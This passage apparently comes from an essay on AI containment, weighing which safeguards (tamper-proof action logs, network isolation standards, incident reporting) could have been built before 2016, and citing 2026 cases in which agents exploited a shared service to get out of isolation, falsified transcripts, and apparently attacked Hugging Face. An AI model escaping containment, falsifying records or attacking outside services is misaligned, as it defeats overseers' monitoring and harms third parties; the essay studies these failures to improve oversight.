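OpenAI's leaders have since argued that good goals may not be enough either. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman said that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They proposed limits on how far such systems may surpass people, with the first threshold depending mainly on whether developers can still monitor them.

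It takes little speculation to argue that the restraints on 2026 models were immature in July, because OpenAI already had most of the missing measures or could introduce them within weeks. The argument that restraints will eventually fail is about later models, and so far it rests on a trend between two models.

### What people could have done before 2016

Some of the work had to wait until suitable models existed. Nobody could study how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects its plans before models reasoned in writing. Monitoring for patterns in internal activity requires a trained network, and so does testing for hacking ability or deception. Researchers in 2010 could have listed the questions, as Yudkowsky nearly did in 2001, but they would have had no suitable models on which to test the answers.

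Much of what the companies introduced in 2026 needed no advanced AI. OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing records of agents' actions that nobody can edit afterwards. Yudkowsky had specified such storage for his flight recorder, and an institute with a few programmers could have built and attacked a small version. METR's discovery of falsified transcripts shows that the precaution was worthwhile.

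Isolation is a less clear case. Computer security specialists had studied it for decades, and blocking all outgoing connections by default was not new when Anthropic did it on its computing clusters. But before 2016 there was hardly any standard for applying such knowledge to a program that might search for a way out. Researchers could have written one using ordinary software and human attackers. Under that standard, a shared service might have counted as part of the box if the program inside could reach it. Such a service was the weak point at OpenAI. The standard would not have revealed the particular flaws that the agents found.

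A containment standard might also have gone unused. Ten years after Babcock and colleagues published their containment requirements, Anthropic still relied on one layer of defence in tests run by outsiders, and OpenAI had not used its monitors in the tests that most needed them. The companies had the knowledge and money by then, but they were in a hurry, and more containment research would not have changed that.

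Incident reporting looks like the best missed opportunity, because it requires few resources and other industries had long practised it. After July, OpenAI wrote clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. None of these rules depends on how a model works. An employee saw the first signs in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A rule that sent such reports to someone with the authority to halt the training would have been most useful then.
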